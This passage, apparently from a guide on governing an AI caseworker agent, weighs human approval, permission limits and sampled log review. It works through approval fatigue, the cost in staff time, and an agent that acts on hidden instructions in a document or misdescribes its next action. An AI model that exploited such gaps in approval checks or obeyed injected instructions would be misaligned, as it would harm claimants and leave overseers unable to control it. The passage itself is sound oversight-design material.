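| Can it prevent harm? | Yes, if the caseworker examines each request | Yes, for actions outside the limits | Only by preventing a repetition |
| Main cost | Staff time at every step | The agent can do less | Staff time for the cases sampled |
| Likely failure | He approves without reading | A permitted action is wrong | The harm has already happened |

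A caseworker who handles 40 claims a day and approves every action the agent takes must give 480 approvals, which take four hours at 30 seconds each. Most of these actions are harmless, such as opening a record, so the caseworker will probably get used to clicking "approve" and may do the same when the action would stop a payment.

Permission limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. An agent that has no technical means to stop a payment can't stop one, even if the model mistakes hidden instructions in a document for an order from the office. But an agent that may only send letters could still send 5,000 wrong ones overnight, so the office should limit the number of actions as well as their type. Staff can review the log afterwards to find such mistakes and see which limits to tighten. That review doesn't involve a person in the original decision, which matters under the legal tests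 described earlier.

The office could let the agent fetch records and prepare drafts within its limits, check a sample of its work afterwards, and require approval only for stopping a payment. This would reduce the caseworker's approvals from 480 a day to 40. If he still spent four hours on them, he would have six minutes for each, enough to read the payslips and compare the income records. The approval screen should show the payslips and the exact command, because the agent's description of its next action may be wrong.
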